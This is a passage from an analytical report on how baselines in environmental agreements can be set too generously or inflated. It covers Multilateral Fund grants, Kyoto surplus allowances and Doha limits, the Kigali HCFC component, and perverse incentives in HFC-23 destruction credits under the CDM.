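For factories, the Fund pays the demonstrated extra cost or the ceiling, whichever is lower. This limits what a party can gain by reporting a high figure. The old CFC freeze similarly capped allowances at 0.3 kilograms per person, but the Kigali formula has no such cap.

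The Fund exists to help developing countries, so it reduces grants for factories with owners in developed ones. If such owners hold 15 per cent of a factory, the grant falls by 15 per cent. TEAP used 15 per cent as the average for all manufacturing. As with the cut-off date, the gas still counts towards the baseline even where the Fund won't pay to replace it.

Independent verification guards against a country taking the first instalment and then ignoring its limits. From 2026 the Executive Committee selects low-consuming countries for verification if they are due another instalment the following year and have not yet been funded to check their HFC figures. Each can get up to $30,000 and must submit the results with its request for the next payment. That is a lot to spend on checking a grant of $135,000, which probably explains why the Fund doesn't pay for a check every year. The check covers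 recent consumption, and including the baseline years, as Armenia agreed to do, is voluntary.

The Fund can also withhold or reduce later payments when a country exceeds the consumption limits in its agreement. An inflated baseline weakens this deterrent because the limits usually start from the baseline, and higher limits are easier to meet.

The Fund's rule for one minor use of HFCs is harder to exploit. Foam makers often import ready-mixed chemicals that already contain HFCs, which many countries do not count as consumption in their Article 7 reports. In May 2025 the Executive Committee based the maximum grant for replacing them on average imports in 2022–2024. Those years were already over, so nobody could raise the average by importing more.

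### Paying factories to stop production

More is at stake when the Fund pays producers to close. Under the HFC guidelines, it can compensate them for lost profits and dismissed workers, so a producer has reason to make its capacity and expected sales look large. The Executive Committee will decide on compensation case by case, after countries have officially reported their production.

In the earlier phase-out of HCFCs, China's agreement with the Executive Committee sets a maximum of $385 million for ending all its HCFC production for controlled uses. By 2026 the Committee had approved $95 million for the first stage and another $67 million. China can't raise the fixed maximum by reporting more production later, but the maximum doesn't correct figures that were already too high when the two sides negotiated it.

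A verification report found that China had kept within its HCFC limits for 2024. Its output that year was 61 per cent below its baseline, according to TEAP. These findings are good evidence about recent production, but they don't show whether producers raised their output in 2009 and 2010, the baseline years, or how much capacity would have stayed in use without the payments.

India asked for a technical audit of its HCFC producers, which normally comes before a closure grant. The Executive Committee had not approved the audit by December 2025, and members had India's production plan removed from the Fund's business plan. The dispute shows that the Committee can refuse even to begin calculating a grant, but not that India's production figures were wrong.

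In Venezuela, the Fund risked paying for a closure that had already happened. The country's baseline for HCFC production was 123 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, but it had reported no production since 2019. The government has promised to ban production by 2027, and the Executive Committee agreed to its revised plan on the understanding that the Fund would pay nothing more for it.

### Two sets of national data

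Besides its Article 7 data, each country that receives money from the Fund sends it a yearly country programme report, which divides consumption among uses such as refrigerator factories, foam and servicing. Comparing the two could reveal mistakes, but it is difficult. The Ozone Secretariat reported that countries enter HFCs in the Fund's reports as pure gases and as blends, some under trade names, and that only a few explain what the blends contain. In Article 7 data, they may use pure gases, blends or both. Ten tonnes of the blend R-404A in one report can therefore appear in the other as 4.4 tonnes of HFC-125, 5.2 of HFC-143a and 0.4 of HFC-134a. The Fund's staff also found a few plain reporting errors.

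TEAP also found errors in how the country programme reports divided consumption among uses. Some low-consuming countries had wrongly entered gas under manufacturing, while some larger ones had left manufacturing consumption out. TEAP kept the Article 7 totals and estimated the division from market data. Such errors can affect grants even when the national total is right, because the Fund pays at most $5.10 per kilogram in servicing but up to $16.50 in commercial refrigeration factories.

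Late reports make comparison harder still. According to EIA, only 100 of 144 countries had sent their country programme data for 2025 by June 2026, and 12 of the other 44 had funding requests before the Executive Committee. None of the explanations for the gaps involves deceit, but they make it easy for a country with false figures to blame blends or sector codes for a mismatch.

### Kerr's argument about hidden costs

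A country can misreport its costs as well as its quantities. Kerr, whose 1995 paper describes the old CFC rule, modeled developed countries paying a developing country to protect the environment when only the developing country knows what that costs. A country with low costs can claim that they are high, so the payers have to pay it more than its true costs to give it a reason to report them honestly.

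Suppose one country can cut its HFC use for $5 a kilogram and another for $15, and each could cut 100 tonnes. A fund that can't tell them apart and wants both cuts has to pay each country $15 a kilogram, or $3 million in all. The country with the lower costs makes a profit of $1 million.

The fund could instead ask the expensive country for only 40 tonnes and pay it $600,000. The cheap country would then make only $400,000 by posing as the expensive one. Offering it $900,000 for its full 100 tonnes, which cost it $500,000, is enough to remove its reason to pose as the expensive one. The fund spends half as much but gets 60 fewer tonnes of cuts. Kerr's central result is that when countries already know their costs, the payers do best to accept too small a cut from the expensive ones, because that lowers what they must pay the others.

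In general, a country's profit from the contract, once it has joined and learned its costs, is:

- profit at cost μ = the sum, over all costs s from μ up to the highest possible cost, of (cut the contract asks for at cost s − cut the country would make anyway)

The country with the highest costs makes no profit, and the lower a country's costs, the more it makes. If the two sides sign before anyone knows the costs, the payers can recover the expected profit through an entry payment, and nobody has to settle for too small a cut. Kerr thought the 1990 deal on CFCs partly worked this way, because many developing countries did not yet know their own costs and the Fund's early grants helped them find out. Their "entry payment" was mostly a promise to accept limits ten years later.

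The argument partly applies to the Fund. A firm knows more about its own conversion costs than the Fund does, and it can see from the published ceilings how much it might get away with asking for. Kerr expected large projects to profit most, since designing a project and getting it approved costs a lot even when the project is small.

But grants have averaged less than the ceilings. TEAP estimated $373 million for the last HCFC cuts in 25 countries using the Fund's past average costs in manufacturing, and $508 million using the guideline figures. Either the Fund's reviewers have held costs down or many applicants have asked for less than the maximum. Firms may still have profited, since an average grant below the ceiling can exceed the true cost.

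The Fund also can't make much use of Kerr's remedy. The treaty requires the same percentage cuts from every country in a group, so the Fund can't let countries where cuts are expensive make smaller ones.

The most important difference is that Kerr's payers can see how much each country cuts. With an inflated baseline they can't, because part of the reported cut is gas that nobody ever used. This part of the cut costs nothing, so the whole payment for it is profit. Checking a factory's costs more carefully would not catch this, because the false figure is the number of kilograms, not the cost per kilogram.

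Kerr's model also covers a single deal, and Kerr notes that countries have more reason to hide their costs when the parties will negotiate again. The Fund plans to revisit its servicing rates in 2028. The ratchet effect applies here too, because a country that meets its first limits cheaply gives the Executive Committee an argument for paying less next time.

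## Baselines made too generous by negotiation

A party can receive far more allowances than it needs even if it reports its figures truthfully and never increases production to raise them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Ukraine received more than twice as many allowances for 2008–2012 as it needed to cover its emissions. Its baseline was its emissions in 1990, seven years before governments adopted the treaty, so Ukrainian producers could not have raised their emissions that year to earn allowances. The excess came from the base year and the percentage of base-year emissions that governments agreed on, so more honest reporting would not have removed it.

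### Ukraine's surplus and the Kyoto total

A country's allowances for 2008–2012 were its base-year emissions, multiplied by its target and by five. The final figures for Ukraine are in the UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for Ukraine for the first commitment period* (2017), published by the UN's climate secretariat:

- allowances = 920.8 million tonnes × 100% × 5 = 4,604 million
- emissions in 2008–2012 = 1,999 million tonnes
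- surplus = 4,604 million − 1,999 million = 2,605 million, or 57 per cent of the allowances

The target of 100 per cent let Ukraine emit as much each year as in 1990. But its emissions had fallen 44 per cent below that level by 1995 and 55 per cent by 2004, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Ukraine* (2007). Ukraine could have increased its emissions by three quarters from their 1995 level and still met its target. If the negotiators had kept the 100 per cent target but used 1995 as the base year, the surplus would have been about 601 million allowances.

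Russia had the same target and a much larger economy. It received 16.6 billion allowances, and by 2012 its emissions were 31 per cent below the base year, according to the UNFCCC's *Annual compilation and accounting report for Annex B Parties* (2015). The next table lists the ten largest surpluses estimated by the market analysts Point Carbon (2012). Its targets and emission changes, which exclude land use, come from Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

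| Country | Surplus, million allowances | Target, change from base year | Actual change by 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5,873 | 0% | −29% |
| Ukraine | 2,594 | 0% | −55% |
| Poland | 752 | −6% | −32% |
| Romania | 669 | −8% | −46% |
| United Kingdom | 514 | −12.5% | −15% |
| Germany | 489 | −21% | −18% |
| Japan | 430 | −6% | +7% |
| Bulgaria | 318 | −8% | −47% |
| France | 263 | 0% | −2% |
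| Hungary | 205 | −6% | −31% |

The net surplus across all countries was about 13.1 billion allowances, and Russia and Ukraine held almost two thirds of that. Point Carbon's estimate for Ukraine was within half a per cent of the final figure, which suggests its other estimates are also reliable.

Not all of this surplus was "hot air". Emissions in western Europe fell partly because of climate policy and partly because of the recession that began in 2008, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Japan's emissions were well above its target in 2005, so much of its surplus presumably came from credits it had bought, forest credits or the recession. Russia, Ukraine and most of their neighbours had a surplus because their emissions were already well below the agreed levels when governments set the targets (Kollmuss 2013, *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*).

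### Choosing the base year

The Kyoto rules gave countries several ways to get a higher baseline from accurate data. Former communist countries could use a base year other than 1990. Hungary used its average for 1985–1987, Slovenia 1986, Bulgaria and Poland 1988, and Romania 1989. This was fair because industry in some of these countries was already shrinking by 1990, and a country should not get a smaller allowance just because its industrial collapse started early. But an earlier base year also gave a larger surplus to countries whose emissions had fallen permanently.

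For HFCs and two other kinds of fluorinated gas, any country could use 1995 instead of 1990 as its base year. HFCs had barely come into use in 1990, so the later year usually gave the higher figure. Ukraine kept 1990 because its only recorded emissions of these gases came from a family other than HFCs, and they had fallen from about 203,000 tonnes in 1990 to 153,000 in 1995. The choice gave Ukraine about 250,000 more allowances, a trivial number next to its 4.6 billion. Still, a country that sees the figures for both years before choosing will naturally take the higher one.

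Australia gained much more from a clause about land, which people called the Australia clause because it mattered far more to Australia than to any other country. Kyoto baselines normally left out forests and land use, but the clause let a country add its 1990 emissions from land clearing to its baseline if its land use and forests had been a net source that year.

Suppose a country emitted 100 tonnes from energy and industry and 30 from clearing land in 1990, and its target is 108 per cent of that total. Its yearly allowance is about 140 tonnes. If emissions from clearing fall to 5 tonnes, emissions from energy and industry can grow by 35 per cent, to 135 tonnes, without exceeding the limit.

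Australia's target was 108 per cent of its baseline, and its emissions without land use had already risen by 25.6 per cent by 2005. With land use included, the rise was only 4.5 per cent, and Barrett concluded that Australia would have to do very little to comply. In 2012 it emitted 544 million tonnes from energy, industry, farming and waste, plus a net 21 million from clearing and planting forests. Its average yearly allowance was 592 million. By Kollmuss's figures, it ended the five years with about 159 million spare allowances.

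The clause had a reasonable defence too. Clearing forests emits carbon dioxide, and Australia had to count clearing in 2008–2012 as well as in 1990. Leaving it out of the baseline would have given Australia no reward for clearing less. But much of the fall in clearing came before 1997, so Australia was partly getting credit for a reduction that had already happened.

### What expert review changed

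Before the UN fixed a country's allowances, a team of experts reviewed its base-year figures. The team for Ukraine visited Kyiv in April 2007 and questioned several estimates. Ukraine then recalculated its emissions from sources including aviation, ammonia plants and landfills, which lowered its base-year total from 925.4 million tonnes to 920.8 million. This reduction of half a per cent left it with 22.6 million fewer allowances over the five years.

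The review lowered Ukraine's baseline, but this reduced its surplus by less than 1 per cent. One country's case isn't enough to tell which way corrections usually went. The experts could question whether Ukraine had measured its 1990 emissions correctly, but had no say over whether 1990 was a sensible base year.

Checks on Montreal Protocol baselines have the same limit, since invoices cannot show whether the parties chose the right years or formula.

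### What countries sold and kept

A surplus allowance lets the world emit more only if somebody uses it. Countries could sell their spare allowances, keep them for the next period, or turn them into credits for domestic projects that cut emissions and sell the credits. Some Russian projects earned these credits by destroying HFC-23. A country with a large surplus loses almost nothing by issuing such a credit, even if the project never cut emissions, because it gives up an allowance it did not need. Its government therefore has little reason to check the project carefully.

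Ukraine could carry over 2,001 million of its 2,605 million surplus allowances into the next period. The other 604 million had left its accounts, presumably through sales and project credits. Russia parted with far fewer, and at the end of 2014 its accounts still held 16,356 million of its original 16,617 million allowances, over 98 per cent. Together, the two countries had parted with about a tenth of their surplus.

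Countries with surplus allowances had trouble finding buyers. Carbon Market Watch's *Point Carbon Study on the Carry-Over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* compares the surplus of 13.1 billion allowances with an estimated demand of 11.5 million, about a thousandth as much. One reason was that the United States, which would probably have been the largest buyer, never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

### The limits agreed in Doha

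By 2012 the main worry was the next period, 2013–2020, because Kyoto's rules let countries carry all their unused allowances into it. The Climate Action Network, an alliance of campaign groups, put the surplus at almost three times the European Union's yearly emissions in its *CAN Position* (2012). Kollmuss calculated that if countries with new targets could use the whole surplus, they would need no further cuts until well after 2020. Poland wanted to keep the old rules and blocked a common EU position for years, until the second week of the Doha talks in December 2012.

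The parties let countries keep their old surplus but restricted what they could do with it:

- A country could use its own old surplus only if its emissions in 2013–2020 exceeded its new allowances.
- A country could buy old surplus from others only up to 2 per cent of its original allowances for 2008–2012. For Australia, that was about 59 million.
- A country without a target for 2013–2020 could not sell its surplus to a country with one. This shut out Russia, which held more surplus than anyone else.

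Several likely buyers went further. Australia, Japan, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Norway and Switzerland declared that they would not buy old surplus for use in the new period, and the EU stated that its climate laws did not allow anyone to use it. These declarations may have mattered more than the 2 per cent limit, because countries with surplus could not sell it without willing buyers.

The parties also limited the new allowances, which would otherwise have been too generous, like the earlier ones. Ukraine had offered to keep its emissions 24 per cent below their 1990 level, which would have let it emit about 80 per cent more than it did in 2008–2010. Under the Doha Amendment, a country had to cancel any new allowances above eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008–2010. By Kollmuss's figures, this removed about 3.6 billion allowances, 2.5 billion of them from Ukraine. Countries with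 new targets would have had a surplus of 2.7 billion allowances without the rule, but had a shortfall of 2.2 billion with it.

Together, the two sets of rules gave a country with a loose target a reason to tighten it. Kollmuss gives the example of a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990, promised to stay at 80 per cent of that, and emitted 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2010. Its target entitles it to 9,600 allowances over eight years, but it has to cancel 1,600, which leaves 8,000. If it then emits 1,100 tonnes a year, or 8,800 in total, it is 800 allowances short, yet it can't use its old surplus because its emissions are still below 9,600. If it had promised to stay at 1,000 tonnes a year, it would have had the same 8,000 usable allowances and could have covered the gap from its old surplus.

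The years 2008–2010 were also a clever choice because they were recent enough to be close to what countries needed, but already over, so nobody could inflate the figures. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to leave the treaty over this choice. The amendment took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### The price of participation

Critics, including Barrett in 2008, warned that countries could meet their targets by buying surplus allowances ("hot air") without lowering world emissions. If Japan buys a million allowances that Russia would never have used, Japan can emit a million tonnes more while Russia's emissions stay the same, and both countries still comply.

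Defenders of the surplus usually argue that there would have been no treaty without it. Kyoto could take effect only if the countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 per cent of the 1990 carbon dioxide emissions of all countries with targets. The United States, which had produced 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001. Russia had produced 17 per cent, so without it the remaining countries could reach no more than 47 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

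Barrett agreed that Russia and the other transition economies took part because they had received surplus emission allowances, but he thought the resulting treaty was worth little because very few countries had to cut their emissions under it. This motive is hard to prove, however, because Russia also wanted to join the World Trade Organization, and the EU agreed to support its entry a few months before Russia ratified Kyoto.

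The surplus did less harm than the critics feared, at least up to 2014, because Russia had transferred so few of its allowances. But the critics deserve some of the credit. Without their objections, buyers might not have been embarrassed to buy hot air, and the Doha limits might not exist. The defence also doesn't explain why the surplus had to be so large. A target just above Russia's expected emissions would have cost it nothing to meet, and a surplus half the size would still have given it something to sell. Nobody can know whether Russia would have accepted either.

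### The HCFC component at Kigali

The Kigali Amendment makes a similar concession to developing countries by adding 65 per cent of their 2009–2010 HCFC baseline to their average HFC consumption when calculating their HFC baselines. Without this addition, a country that still cooled its buildings mainly with HCFCs in 2020–2022 would have had an HFC baseline too small to let it replace HCFCs with HFCs.

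The 65 per cent figure came from the older schedule for HCFCs, which required developing countries to reduce them to 65 per cent of their baseline by 2020. Negotiators assumed that countries would follow that schedule, according to the Green Cooling Initiative's *Risks to environmental integrity of the Paris Agreement*. But many countries cut HCFCs much faster, some to zero, with money from the Multilateral Fund.

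To see who gains, suppose three countries each need 100 units of refrigerant a year (measured by warming effect) and have an HCFC baseline of 100. One keeps to the schedule. The other two cut their HCFC use to 10 by 2020–2022, one by switching to HFCs and the other to hydrocarbons, which the treaty doesn't limit.

| | On schedule | Fast, switched to HFCs | Fast, switched to hydrocarbons |
|---|---|---|---|
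| HCFC use in 2020–2022 | 65 | 10 | 10 |
| HFC use in 2020–2022 | 35 | 90 | 0 |
| HFC baseline | 35 + 65 = 100 | 90 + 65 = 155 | 0 + 65 = 65 |
| HFCs needed if they replace all remaining HCFCs | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Spare allowance | 0 | 55 | 55 |

Both fast countries get 55 units they don't need. In general, as long as a country's need for refrigerant stays constant:

- spare allowance = 65% of HCFC baseline − HCFCs still in use during the baseline years

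The country that switched to HFCs also counts the same cooling twice, because the first part of the formula includes its new HFC use and the second part includes the HCFCs they replaced. It has done nothing dishonest, and may have switched because of the advice and funding it received.

### How large the excess is

EIA estimates that HCFC use in developing countries as a whole averaged 41 per cent of the baseline in 2020–2022, instead of the assumed 65 per cent. This estimate is probably too low, because the 2020 figure of 49 per cent covers all 147 countries, but the 2021 and 2022 figures cover only countries with about two fifths of the total baseline.

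By 2024, HCFC use across all 147 countries had fallen to 35.9 per cent. If it fell steadily from 49 per cent in 2020, it averaged about 46 per cent over 2020–2022. The HCFC component would then be about 19 percentage points too high, and a little under a third of it would not correspond to any remaining HCFC use.

Converting this to warming effect requires a guess about which HCFCs countries used:

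- excess = 19.3% × baseline of 35,814 tonnes, weighted by ozone damage = about 6,900 tonnes
- if all of it was HCFC-22 = about 230 million CO2-equivalent tonnes a year
- if half was HCFC-22 and half HCFC-141b, a gas for making foam = about 140 million

For comparison, China's total HFC consumption in 2024 was 572 million tonnes. The estimate includes the hot countries in group 2, whose baseline years are only now ending. Their HCFC use has kept falling while the 65 per cent stays fixed, so their excess could be proportionally larger.

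Countries may need some of this room, because air conditioning is spreading quickly in poor, hot countries and the pandemic held down HFC use in two or three of the baseline years. EIA accepts that the parties were right to allow for some growth, but argues that the HCFC component greatly overestimated that growth in most countries. Even a component that matched actual HCFC use would be generous to a country that replaces its last HCFCs with hydrocarbons instead of HFCs.

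The effect is clear in the plans that countries submit to the Multilateral Fund. Of the 73 plans approved by December 2025, 61 allow a country to use more HFCs in 2029 than it used on average in 2020–2022, although 2029 is the year of the first required cut. The table shows some of the plans still awaiting approval at that time.

| Country | HCFC component as share of baseline | Planned limit for 2029 compared with 2020–2022 average | HFC use in 2024 as share of baseline |
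|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 60% | +114% | 100% |
| Mongolia | 49% | +75% | 97% |
| South Africa | 37% | +36% | 73% |
| Ethiopia | 34% | +36% | 58% |
| Tanzania | 17% | +8% | 66% |
| Angola | 9% | −1% | 100% |
| Serbia | 6% | −5% | 89% |

EIA notes a strong correlation between the second and third columns, but it mostly follows from arithmetic. If the HCFC component is more than 10 per cent of a country's baseline, a country that makes only the required 10 per cent cut will still be above its earlier average.

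In the last column, Ethiopia and Tanzania are far below their baselines, which suggests that they have not needed the extra room so far. Botswana used nearly all of its room within two years. Its HFC consumption in 2024 was two and a half times its 2020–2022 average and only 143 CO2-equivalent tonnes below its limit. Angola's was 19 tonnes below its own limit. Consumption would come this close to the limit if the government divided the whole limit into import quotas and importers used them in full. Botswana may have needed the HFCs, but a generous limit can also lead importers to bring in more than they would under a tighter one.

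The Fund's staff ran into the problem when they tried to calculate the plans' effect on the climate. EIA reports that they found almost all the approved plans would appear to harm the climate if measured against countries' latest consumption. The staff objected, fairly, that this method ignores emissions that would have occurred without the plans. But estimating those emissions requires a forecast of growth, and countries have a reason to forecast a lot of it. All 11 group 1 countries with plans awaiting approval in December 2025 predicted significant growth to 2029, yet five of them had used less in 2024 than in the baseline years.

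### Mali and Guinea

The HCFC component differs enormously between countries. In Mali, which has asked for a higher baseline, it makes up about 320,300 of the 399,935 CO2-equivalent tonnes, or 80 per cent. In Guinea, which corrected its HCFC and HFC figures together, it makes up 1 per cent. Guinea's baseline now works out as follows:

- average HFC consumption in 2020–2022 = 1,779,953
- HCFC component = 65% × (33,757 + 24,707) ÷ 2 = 19,000
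- baseline = 1,798,954 after rounding

Before the correction, Guinea's HCFC component was about 484,000 tonnes, 25 times the corrected figure. Errors in its 2009 and 2010 records would have given it that much extra HFC allowance in 2024, even if its HFC figures had been correct. Other countries' old HCFC figures should therefore be checked too.

The formula is generous to developing countries on average, but some have baselines that are too low despite a large HCFC component. If the revised figures Mali has submitted are right, its HFC average was far too low, and the HCFC component made up only part of the shortfall. HCFCs account for almost half of Mongolia's baseline, yet the country exceeded it by 19 per cent in 2025, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

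### China's room to grow

China consumed 769 million CO2-equivalent tonnes of HFCs in 2023, or 85 per cent of its baseline, and 572 million in 2024, or 63 per cent. The next table compares these amounts with China's limits.

| Years | Limit, million tonnes | Room above 2023 consumption | Room above 2024 consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 905 | 136 | 333 |
| 2029–2034 | 815 | 45 | 243 |
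| 2035–2039 | 634 | −136 | 62 |
| 2040–2044 | 453 | −317 | −119 |

If China's consumption stays at its 2024 level, the treaty will not require any cuts until 2040. Its production in 2024 was also slightly below its limit for 2035. Clare Perry of EIA, quoted by Climate Control News, called the extra room "untenable" based on the 2023 figure alone. But consumption in 2024 may have been unusually low if buyers had stocked up before the quotas began. Average consumption over the two years was 671 million tonnes, about three quarters of the baseline, and at that level China would have to start cutting in 2035.

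The HCFC component explains a good part of this gap. If at least half of China's HCFC baseline was HCFC-22, the component accounts for at least 200 million tonnes of China's baseline. China has also been cutting HCFCs faster than the treaty requires. It planned to cut HCFC consumption to 73.2 per cent below the baseline by 2025, against a required 67.5 per cent, according to Refindustry's *China issues national plan to reduce HCFC and HFC use by 2030*.

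Some of the gap could instead be baseline inflation, since Chinese producers were competing for quota in the baseline years. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries as a group peaked in 2022 and then fell. The Secretariat treats the early fall as a significant achievement, but baseline inflation would also produce a peak in 2022, the last baseline year for group 1.

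### Old figures or recent ones

EIA wants the Fund to calculate the climate benefit of a plan from each country's actual HCFC use in 2020–2022 instead of the fixed 65 per cent. That would make the calculation more realistic, and countries can no longer change how much they used in those years. It would have been risky to adopt the same method in 2016 for setting the baselines themselves, because every tonne of HCFCs a country used in 2020–2022 would have raised its HFC baseline, giving it a reason to slow down its HCFC cuts. The fixed share of an old baseline was too generous, but countries could not inflate it after 2016.

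Old figures give too large an allowance when use or emissions have been falling, as with Ukraine's emissions and the world's HCFCs, and too small a one when they have been growing, as with HFCs in most developing countries. Negotiators can offset a known trend by adjusting the percentage of the baseline that they allow. In 1997 they could have given Ukraine 60 per cent of its 1990 emissions, which would still have been more than it needed.

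The parties could also make a correction like the one in Doha later, based on recent consumption that countries can no longer change. If they capped China's baseline at its average consumption in 2023 and 2024, the baseline would fall by about a quarter. But they could probably surprise countries this way only once, because the ratchet effect would return: a country that expects another correction has a reason to keep its consumption high until then.

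## Credits for destroying HFC-23 and the incentive to produce more of it

Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a baseline set how much money a factory could earn, whereas in most of the cases so far it set how much of a substance a party could use or emit. Before the CDM, makers of the refrigerant HCFC-22 in developing countries vented their by-product HFC-23 into the air, according to Wara's *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*. An incinerator destroys nearly all of it at little cost. By November 2010, 19 projects to destroy HFC-23 had earned 52 per cent of all CDM credits, according to the CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)*.

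### What the waste was worth

At the time, destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, because the CDM counted it as 11,700 tonnes of CO2. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year and its waste rate (the weight of HFC-23 as a share of the HCFC-22) is 3 per cent:

- HFC-23 = 10,000 × 3% = 300 tonnes
- credits = 300 × 11,700 = 3.51 million

At a waste rate of 1.5 per cent, the same plant earns half as many credits. The next table uses Wara's prices from the mid-2000s, which were €10 for a credit, €1.60 for a kilogram of HCFC-22 and €2,950 for destroying a tonne of HFC-23.

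| | 3% waste | 1.5% waste |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destroyed, tonnes | 300 | 150 |
| Credits, million | 3.51 | 1.76 |
| Income from credits, € million | 35.1 | 17.6 |
| Cost of destruction, € million | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Sales of HCFC-22, € million | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The dirtier plant makes about €17 million a year more than the cleaner one. The cleaner plant wastes less raw material, but even if it turned the 150 tonnes it saves into HCFC-22, it would earn only another €240,000.

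A plant could also get more credits by making more HCFC-22. Each kilogram of HCFC-22 brought €3.51 in credits for destroying the HFC-23 that came with it, and the destruction cost €0.09, so the waste was worth more than twice as much as the product. Öko-Institut (2004), a German research institute, had warned of this before the first credits were issued. It assumed that HCFC-22 cost $1.70 a kilogram to make and that the waste rate was 4 per cent. At $3 a credit, the net cost of HCFC-22 fell to $0.67. At $5 it fell to −$0.41, so a plant would profit from making HCFC-22 even if nobody bought it.

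China, which had most of the plants, took 65 per cent of the credit income in tax. At €10 a credit, this left the plants €1.23 for each kilogram of HCFC-22, about three quarters of its selling price. The tax weakened the plants' incentive but gave the government a financial stake in the credits. Wara put the government's expected revenue at over $2 billion. If China had required its plants to destroy HFC-23, they would have lost their eligibility, because the CDM paid only for cuts that would not have happened anyway.

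The scheme was an expensive way to destroy HFC-23. Developing countries made enough HCFC-22 in 2005 to earn about 83 million credits a year, worth €830 million at €10 each. Wara put the cost of destroying all their HFC-23 at about $31 million a year.

### How the limits became targets

The board that ran the CDM knew about the problem early. It ordered a review of its rules for HFC-23 in September 2004, according to UNFCCC (2005), and approved a stricter version in May 2005. The new version limited both the waste rate and the output that could earn credits:

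- credits = 11,700 × (actual waste rate or its ceiling, whichever is lower) × (actual HCFC-22 output or its limit, whichever is lower)

A plant's ceiling was its lowest yearly waste rate in 2000–2004 or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. Its output limit was its highest yearly production in the same period.

A plant could have inflated the output limit much more easily than the ceiling. Because the ceiling used the lowest year, a plant would have had to waste more in every year to raise it, whereas a single high year was enough to raise the output limit. If a plant with 3 per cent waste made one more tonne of HCFC-22 in its highest-output year, it could earn another 351 credits in each later year, as long as it maintained that output. Those credits were worth about €24,600 over a seven-year crediting period, which plants could renew, while a tonne of the refrigerant sold for €1,600.

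Some plants may have expected the output limits and increased production to raise them. Wara found that output at the participating plants rose by 50 per cent over 2002–2004, when analysts had predicted 33 per cent for the industry. If the whole difference was produced to raise the limits, they were about 13 per cent too high. The board's study found that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last year of their baseline data.

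Neither finding establishes a motive, as both sources acknowledge. Demand was growing fast, so output would normally be highest in the last year, and some plants had switched from CFCs to HCFC-22. A manager who raised production in 2004 to get a higher limit would also have had to guess that credits would be limited by past output, a rule the board approved the following year. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, the CDM announced its HFC-23 programme in 2003, but the first two versions of the method did not include this limit.

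Wara also found it significant that the waste rates in the plants' baseline data averaged 2.99 per cent, just below the 3 per cent maximum. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board had chosen that maximum as a rough average for developing countries.

Once the limits were in force, it was most profitable for a plant to keep its waste rate at the ceiling or slightly above it. A higher rate earned no extra credits, and each tenth of a percentage point below the ceiling reduced the example plant's credits by 117,000 a year, worth €1.17 million. Plants also had good reason to produce HCFC-22 up to their output limit even when it was selling badly, and much less reason to produce more than that.

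The board limited credits to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004. Otherwise, firms could have built plants just to earn credits. The CDM Methodologies Panel, which advises the board on technical matters, later warned that owners might design a new plant to produce more waste, or leave out ordinary measures that reduce it. A new plant would also have no past waste rate to compare with. But the rule left new plants with no reason to buy an incinerator, and they could go on venting HFC-23. It also gave old plants a reason to stay open longer than they otherwise would have.

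### What plants did when they could earn no credits

The best evidence comes from the monitoring reports that plants filed to claim their credits. In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch, which later became Carbon Market Watch, sent the CDM an analysis of 163 of these reports. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) compares each plant's waste rate and output with its limits. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce* attributes the analysis to the carbon-market researcher Lambert Schneider, who also published *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011) on the subject.

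Eleven plants kept their waste rates at the ceiling or just above it. Most plants' rates had varied much more in 2000–2004, before they could earn credits. One of the eleven, Changshu 3F in China, had expected its waste rate to exceed its ceiling of 2.88 per cent, and so to destroy some HFC-23 without being paid for it. Its actual rates were 2.90 per cent in 2007 and 2.89 per cent in each of the next three years, according to EIA's *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010).

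Changshu 3F was making less waste than before, but it stopped cutting waste almost exactly at the point where further cuts would have reduced its credits. If the plant would otherwise have cut waste further, this is still baseline inflation, though a before-and-after comparison would not show it.

The steady rates might also come partly from how plants measured them. The board's study notes that the rules did not stop a plant from measuring the HFC-23 in its waste several times and using the most favorable result. A plant that did this would have changed its reported rate without changing its production.

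Two plants allow a better test, because each used up its yearly output limit early and then ran for a whole monitoring period in which it could earn no credits. Both had significantly lower waste rates in those periods. At one, Changshu Haike, the rate averaged 1.1 per cent from December 2008 to April 2009, while HCFC-22 output stayed in its usual range. When the plant could earn credits, its waste rate exceeded its ceiling of 1.64 per cent.

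If the plant would have achieved 1.1 per cent without the CDM, about a third of its credits did not represent any real cut. A plant credited for 1.64 per cent instead of 1.1 gets about 49 per cent too many credits, so the ceiling rules out EIA's claim that the plant received about twice as many as it should have.

This comparison is much more convincing than the clustering at the ceiling, because it follows the same plant with and without the incentive. However, it covers only two plants, and waste rates also depend on the age of the catalyst and how hard the plant is running. A third plant provides similar evidence. Its waste rate was below the ceiling in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one, possibly because its managers had worked out the rules after a few months.

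Plants' output also followed the limits. One plant made a steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, then cut production or shut down, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* (2010) counted twelve plants that stopped at the limit, six that went past it and two that never reached it.

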